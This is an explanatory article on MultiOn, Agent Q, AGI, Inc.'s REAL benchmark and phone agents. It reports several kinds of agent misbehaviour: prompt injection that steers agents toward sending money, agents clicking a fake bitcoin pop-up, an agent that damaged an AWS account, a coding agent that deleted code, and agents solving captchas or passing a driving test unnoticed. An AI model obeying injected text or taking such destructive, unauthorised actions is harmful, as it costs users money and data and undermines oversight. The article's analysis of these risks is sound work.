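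The gains were smaller on WebShop, a simulated shop where the agent must find a particular product. Putta and colleagues started from a different model, which succeeded on 28.6% of the 1,087 test tasks. Search alone raised this to 48.4%, and Agent Q with search reached 50.5%, just above the human average of 50.0%. Without search, Agent Q's training beat ordinary DPO by only 0.9 points. The DPO model's main weakness was nearly always choosing from the first page of results, and search made it look further. Labenz suggested to Garg that the method reached about 95% in both tests, and Garg did not correct him.

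The main practical problem is that Agent Q's search works by trying actions and going back, which isn't always possible on a live website. Putta and colleagues warn that an agent exploring this way could make serious mistakes with bank transfers or sensitive information, and that errors in email, payments or official filings might be hard to reverse. They conclude that this limits where people can safely use Agent Q, and suggest additional safety critics and human involvement in training. A restaurant booking is a lower-risk test, since the customer can usually cancel it.

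At 95.4%, roughly one booking in 22 still fails. In *AGI, Inc*, an early 2025 interview with Cerebral Valley, Garg said that going from 95% to 99% reliability was the most expensive and time-consuming part of building an agent. He also credited the Chinese company DeepSeek with first showing that reinforcement learning works with language models at scale, and said that earlier researchers had not found the right way to do it. On that view, Agent Q was a promising 2024 result on one website but not the general solution.

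### Safety promises and outside doubts

MultiOn's most concrete safeguard was that its agent asked users for approval before paying. Garg told Cerebral Valley in early 2024 only that the agent would "usually" ask before finishing a task. The company also blocked banking sites and other sites it considered risky. In July 2023 Garg argued that most consumer mistakes were reversible, since people can return a purchase or apologise for a message. Labenz had already raised the harder case of money sent through the payment app Venmo, which is difficult to get back.

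Garg worried more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text on a page to trick the agent into following instructions, such as sending money to a crypto wallet. To guard against this, MultiOn in 2023 checked each command before running it. This can block forbidden kinds of action, but an attacker can also do harm with permitted ones, such as typing a message or clicking a button. In early 2024 Garg said that the company had not seen much prompt injection yet. An outside security expert had tested the product and found problems, and the team was building safeguards against them. A year later Garg told Cerebral Valley that MultiOn had seen such attacks, but did not say whether any user had lost money.

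Garg said in 2023 that users could store passwords and credit-card details in the notepad, and he guaranteed that everything stayed on the user's side. But the planner was GPT-4, which runs on OpenAI's servers, so any detail included in its instructions would have left the user's computer. Garg did not explain how the agent avoided this.

Garg said in 2023 that agents should have a kill switch and should not be able to modify their own source code. At the time, the budget for OpenAI usage was in effect the kill switch, because an agent stopped when the money ran out. In early 2024, Garg defended keeping much of MultiOn's technology closed on safety grounds, saying bad actors might use it to build AI viruses or botnets (networks of hijacked computers). That concern is reasonable for software that can operate any website, but closed code also kept the technology from competitors and made the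 safeguards harder for outsiders to check.

Other developers were more cautious about what agents could do. In a July 2023 Reuters article on the new agents, including MultiOn's, eight developers said that current agents were only proofs of concept, which often froze or made nonsensical suggestions. They said that an agent with full access to a computer or payment details could accidentally wipe a drive or buy the wrong thing. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, had chosen to offer a human-supervised product instead, and said that people had to supervise AI constantly, like a baby.

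Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, feared that future agents could form unexpected goals of their own. He warned that unless a person checked every action, agents might do things that "are criminal or could harm people", and he called for more regulation. MultiOn's approval step was much weaker, covering mainly the last action before a purchase. Users could watch the extension do everything else, but Garg planned for the agent to eventually run unwatched on a remote server and notify them when the burger was ready to buy. That would make the product far more useful but remove most of the supervision that Srinivas and Bengio considered necessary.

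### Garg's departure

Garg was still appearing as MultiOn's chief executive in late 2024. By the end of the year, Omar Shaya, the other founder, was signing as CEO. In MultiOn's *EOY Team and Business Updates* (2024), Shaya wrote that Garg had "decided to depart the company to explore new things". He thanked Garg, called the agent market crowded, and announced that MultiOn would become a purely consumer company under a new name. Shaya gave no further reason in the letter and did not mention a spin-out.

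Garg told both Cerebral Valley and Shibu that AGI, Inc. was spun out of MultiOn and that some of MultiOn's founding members had joined it. Luma's event listing, *Next Ai Agent AGI Inc. Launch*, instead advertised a talk by Garg on "the Story Behind the Rebrand". "Rebrand" is misleading, because MultiOn continued under Shaya and took a different name. The confusion is understandable, since the Agent Q paper had already listed its authors' employer as "The AGI Company (MultiOn)". "Spin-out" fits the movement of people, but it is unclear from these accounts whether MultiOn owned part of the new company or transferred any technology to it.

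MultiOn became Please in January 2025, according to YesPress. By 2026 Please was an iPhone app for planning with AI, and the App Store still lists a multion.ai contact address for its provider, Please Platforms, Inc. In *Please*, a Product Hunt launch announcement, Busch describes human "Please Pros" who complete tasks on demand.

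## AGI, Inc. and agents for phones, 2025 to 2026

Garg founded AGI, Inc. at the start of 2025 with some of MultiOn's early team. AGI, Inc.'s company profile also lists Naman Garg, a co-author of the Agent Q paper, as a co-founder. In the early 2025 interview with Cerebral Valley, Garg described the company as a research lab working on agents that people outside the technology industry could trust. He thought existing agents had disappointed most people who tried them, and called Operator, the web agent OpenAI released that January, "more of a toy".

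Garg expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within about three years, or around early 2028, and called this a conservative estimate. He defined AGI as an assistant that knows far more than a typical person across many subjects and can also act with close to 99% accuracy.

He named evaluation as the first bottleneck for agents, because they behave partly at random and so much can go wrong that nobody should trust one without good tests. The second was guardrails, especially for payments, which might include audits, user authorisation and two-factor checks. In *Everyday AGI*, an essay on the company's mission, Garg also supports outside audits, public inspection of the rules an agent follows, and agents that hand control back to a person when they can't handle a task. The essay names no auditor and sets no dates, but the company did release a public test within months.

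### REAL, a test made of copied websites

In *REAL*, Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues (2025) built working replicas of 11 popular websites for testing agents, including Omnizon for Amazon, DashDish for DoorDash and Staynb for Airbnb. Live sites make poor tests because their prices and layouts change, so two agents rarely face the same task, and because a successful test purchase costs money. The replicas keep every price, message and date fixed. The agent starts out logged in, and the replicas have no captchas or other defences against bots.

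The benchmark has 112 tasks. In one, the agent must find the last place the user stayed in London, rebook it for set dates if its rating is high enough, and message the landlord about the earlier visit. A few tasks are deliberately impossible, such as booking a flight that does not exist, to test whether the agent reports that it failed.

Each replica records changes, such as a new order or a sent email, in the browser's local storage. When the agent finishes, a program compares the records from before and after the attempt, and every required change must match exactly. If the task is to find information, a language model grades the answer against a rubric. On tasks that combine both, the agent must pass both checks, and there is no partial credit.

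| Model | Tasks completed, of 112 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 46 | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | 43 | 38.4% |
| o3 | 39 | 34.8% |
| o3-mini | 28 | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 22 | 19.6% |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 14.3% |
| OpenAI's computer-use model | 8 | 7.1% |

The last result is surprising because OpenAI trained that model to operate computers and used it in Operator. Garg and colleagues read its attempts and found that irrelevant details often distracted it and that it skipped the final steps of several tasks. Another common failure was not checking the result. For example, an agent that had to buy two items might add the first, press the wrong button for the second, and then check out with only one item in the cart.

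The scores depend on both the model and the software around it. Garg and colleagues used a simple baseline agent and expected better agents to score higher. In *The Advent of AGI*, a spring 2025 lecture to the CS25 seminar, Garg reported success rates of up to about 50% in tests that included the company's own agent. He said that even 41% was "not good enough" for real use. The NeurIPS conference later published the benchmark as *REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025).

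### What outside researchers found

Garg told Cerebral Valley that an agent able to do a task on the replicas should be able to do it on the real site. But real sites sometimes fail to load, and people hardly notice because they just refresh the page. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) tested whether agents do the same, using software that sits between the agent and the website and replaces some pages with errors.

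With GPT-4o, REAL's baseline agent normally completed 19 of 112 tasks (17.0%). It completed 5 with network errors and 8 with server errors. When Kara and colleagues told the agent to refresh the page after an error, it completed 10 tasks with server errors but only 4 with network errors. The same instruction worked far better on WebVoyager, a benchmark of live websites with its own agent, where network errors had cut the success rate from 42% to 2% and the instruction brought it back to 41%. Both agents used GPT-4o, so much of the weakness on REAL probably comes from the baseline agent's design.

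The most worrying test used a pop-up that offered free bitcoin and led to an unrelated site. GPT-4o clicked its button in 109 of the 112 tasks, and the lowest count among the three models tested was 97. An ordinary success rate on REAL would not reveal this weakness, because the replicas contain no such pop-ups.

Kara and colleagues also disagreed with REAL's designers about scoring. They used the language-model judge throughout because they considered it more accurate than comparing stored records, the method Garg and colleagues had presented as the objective part of the benchmark. This may help explain why GPT-4o scored 17.0% in their tests and 14.3% in the original ones.

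The newest detailed scores come from November 2025. Bi, Hu and Nasir (2025), in *Real-Time Procedural Learning From Experience for AI Agents*, tested an agent made by their company, Altrina, with five models. They gave it a memory that stores what the page looked like, what the agent was trying to do, the action it took and the result, which the agent looks up when it reaches a similar page. This raised the average success rate from 40.3% to 44.1% and cut the average length of a successful task from 25.2 steps to 20.2. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so these scores are a poor guide to how well a current agent would do.

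Bi and colleagues also found that, without the memory, the agent completed 53.7% of tasks at least once in five attempts. If every task had the same 40.3% chance of success on each attempt, that figure would have been about 92%. So the agent could do some tasks fairly dependably and others almost never, and retrying would not have fixed most of its failures.

### From the browser to the phone

In January 2026 AGI, Inc. showed a phone app at CES, the consumer-electronics fair in Las Vegas. The user asks aloud for something such as a taxi to the office, and an agent called AGI-0 carries out the request in the phone's apps. Homecrux, a gadget site, called it the first fully voice-activated, hands-free assistant for smartphones. Apple and Google had offered full voice control of phones for years, but their tools needed a separate command for each tap. AGI-0 is meant to work out the taps itself.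 Peru (2026) wrote in *AGI Is Showing What Hands-Free AI Can Actually Do on a Phone* that the app stood out at the fair, though a trade-show demonstration gives little evidence of how often it fails.

MultiOn's browser agent read the code behind each page, whereas AGI-0 works from images of the screen. Its models take an image and an instruction and produce an action, such as a tap or typed text. The agent then uses a new image of the screen to choose the next action.

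Garg had defended this approach in the CS25 lecture. He estimated that only about 5% of APIs are open to the public, while nearly every service has a screen designed for people, which an agent that can click and type could in principle use. He acknowledged that agents that use APIs are safer and easier to build and control, while nobody can be sure what a screen-operating agent will do. He also said that general-purpose models often fail on unfamiliar interfaces because their developers never trained them for this work.

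The company's other main promise is privacy. In *AGI, Inc. announces Collaboration with Qualcomm Technologies*, published in March 2026, Garg described agents that would run "fully private, fully on-device" on phones with Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips. In the same announcement, he called full on-device processing a goal and mentioned "hybrid" experiences, in which remote servers do part of the work. In a hybrid system, some information from the user's screen may leave the phone, so the promise that data stays on the device applies fully only to tasks the phone can handle alone. Garg also advertised that the agents could work offline, though tasks such as ordering a taxi still require an internet connection.

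Phones can run only fairly small models. According to Counterpoint Research's *AGI on How On-device AI Agents Will Replace Apps on Your Smartphone* (2026), AGI, Inc. was adapting models with up to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the largest would take up about 4 gigabytes of the phone's memory.

Garg has long favoured small models. He told Cerebral Valley that he believed in models that run locally, and in September 2026 TWiT's podcast episode *Infinite Slop* introduced him as a founder "betting against massive AI models". In the CS25 lecture, he said that larger models hallucinate less, but also that small models trained to reason well were the right answer. Both claims can be true if a small model specialises, as Agent Q did in restaurant bookings. But a phone assistant has to work with whatever apps its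 owner has installed, and Garg said that reaching 99.9% on millions of different websites was a hard challenge.

AGI, Inc.'s *Meet AGI-0* reports a 97.4% success rate on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks in 20 Android apps, compared with 74.1% for the nearest competitor listed. Garg says the agent has led the leaderboard since October 2025. But most of the benchmark's apps are simple, such as calendars and note-takers, so the score does not show how well AGI-0 can order a taxi or pay for dinner.

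### Partners, rivals and revenue

Vinesh Sukumar, a Qualcomm vice president, endorsed the collaboration in AGI, Inc.'s announcement. The trade publication Digitimes reported that the platform was open to selected partners and was due to be offered more widely to device makers in the months after the Mobile World Congress (MWC) in Barcelona in March 2026. Lenovo's involvement was more limited. AGI, Inc.'s *AGI Inc. Demonstrates Prototype Mobile-Use Agent Platform at MWC* quotes Lenovo director Jeff Snow calling the joint work a "proof-of-concept demonstration". Neither announcement names a phone that will come with the agent installed.

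AGI, Inc. is the only source for a reported partnership with Visa. Its *Media Features* dates the announcement to 1 September 2025, and according to the company's profile, Visa supplies single-use payment tokens. These tokens limit what a thief can do with stolen details, but they don't stop an agent from buying the wrong thing.

Garg told Shibu in April 2026 that AGI, Inc. also had partnerships with Samsung. In the same interview, he described long efforts to persuade executives at Samsung and Lenovo to consider building the agent into their devices, so "partnerships" probably does not mean that Samsung had agreed to do so.

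Garg also said that essentially no other product did what his did at this level. Two months earlier, Android Developers Blog (2026) had described how Google's Gemini assistant could operate apps for users. They could watch it work and take over at any point, and it alerted them before a sensitive step such as a purchase. Google was still working with only a few app developers, so AGI-0 may well have covered more apps. But Google was a serious competitor because it controls Android and planned to bring the feature to more phones with Android 17.

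The business figures come from Shibu's article and interview. AGI, Inc. raised $8 million in June 2025, its first round, and was raising more in April 2026 on undisclosed terms. Its waiting list had grown from 160,000 people to about 500,000. Garg credited this partly to referral codes, which reward people for signing up their friends, so the list probably overstates how many people would pay. Asked about the previous year's sales, Garg said the company had at least $1 million in revenue, and he expected about $20 million in 2026. AGI, Inc.'s profile lists a starter plan for developers at $19 a month. At that price, $20 million would require about 88,000 customers paying for a full year. Deals with device makers could bring in revenue faster, which helps explain why Garg spent so much time on them.

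In the same interview, Garg said he turned down a job at OpenAI worth nearly $1 million. Neither Shibu nor Garg dates the offer. Shibu writes that it came while Garg was still thinking about starting a company, but one reason Garg gave for refusing was that "we were already getting amazing traction". He may have meant early interest in the new company, or the offer may have come after it launched. Garg also asked his Twitter followers about the offer, and most of the roughly 500 who replied told him to stay with the start-up.

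### The arithmetic of reliability

In the CS25 lecture, Garg set a higher target for agents that handle money, saying that one with access to someone's payments and bank details needs to be close to 99.9% reliable. It matters a great deal whether such a figure refers to one step or a whole task, because if each step succeeds independently with probability p, a task with n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ.

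| Success rate per step | 20 steps | 50 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 8% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 82% | 61% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% | 37% |

AGI, Inc. estimates that the 1,000 steps in its starter plan are enough for about 50 tasks, or about 20 steps for a typical task. In its profile, the company also advertises more than 99.9% reliability on custom workflows, but it doesn't say which workflows or how many runs. A 20-step task would need about 99.995% reliability per step to reach that rate.

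The table fits what Garg told Shibu about the product's failures. The agent was good at tasks of under about 50 steps but easily made mistakes in workflows of 1,000 or more. Some customers used it for risky jobs anyway, and one complained that it had "messed up" an account with AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing service. Garg said the company then issued clear guidelines on what the product was ready for and worked more on safety. He compared agents to Tesla's Autopilot, which also made mistakes early on and improved.

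An agent that corrects its own mistakes can do much better than the table suggests. Suppose it gets 95% of steps right and undoes nine out of ten errors. Only 0.5% of steps then leave an uncorrected error, and its chance of completing 50 steps rises from 8% to 78%. Agent Q relied on this kind of backtracking, which works only when the error can be undone and the agent notices it. The agent in the shopping example didn't notice its error.

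Errors can also make further errors more likely. Garg warned the CS25 class about agents that get stuck repeating the same failed action, running up computing costs. He was also cautious about teams of agents, because they misunderstand one another much as people do and the number of possible conversations grows roughly with the square of the number of agents.

An audience member described an email agent that had sent the same message to an investor five times and a coding agent that had deleted 3,000 lines of code. He said ordinary users would give up after one such mistake, and that nobody could copy every website for testing. Garg replied that models would keep improving and that developers should test agents on perhaps 1,000 situations that matter to them. This is sensible, but 1,000 tests are too few to confirm 99.9% reliability. An agent that fails 0.3% of the time, three times the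 rate that target allows, would still pass all 1,000 about one time in twenty.

For the errors that remain, Garg recommended audit trails and human overrides, like a driver taking the wheel from Autopilot. He told Shibu that much of AGI-0's value lies in hands-free use, such as answering messages while driving, but a driver can't safely watch the agent tap through apps and override its mistakes. Garg also said that anything closely tied to banking carries obvious risk, and that preventing attackers from tricking an agent into sending money was a major focus. A month earlier, his Qualcomm announcement had listed "completing a payment" among the agent's tasks.

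### Whether apps will let agents in

In the lecture, Garg presented the ability to work without anyone's permission as an advantage of screen-operating agents. A developer does not have to pay for an API or ask a company for access, because the agent uses the same screen as a customer. The company may still object. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over a browser agent that shopped in customers' accounts, arguing that the agent had no permission to access them and hid that it was automated. Perplexity's customers had asked the agent to shop for them, just as AGI-0's users do.

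Garg's examples suggest why companies might object. He told the class that the Agent Q project had run thousands of bots on OpenTable, then corrected the number to more like hundreds of thousands. He did not mention whether OpenTable had agreed. He also showed an earlier agent passing California's online driving test while a person held their hands over the keyboard. The motor-vehicle department was recording the screen and watching by camera but did not notice. Garg said the team told the department afterwards.

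Garg said that agents can solve captchas and called the contest "a cat and mouse game". He expected websites to start asking for fingerprints or other proof that a visitor is human. Such checks would stop AGI-0 at the login screen unless its user stepped in or the app's maker agreed to let it through. If they become common, AGI, Inc. will need permission from app makers, which Garg hoped to avoid.
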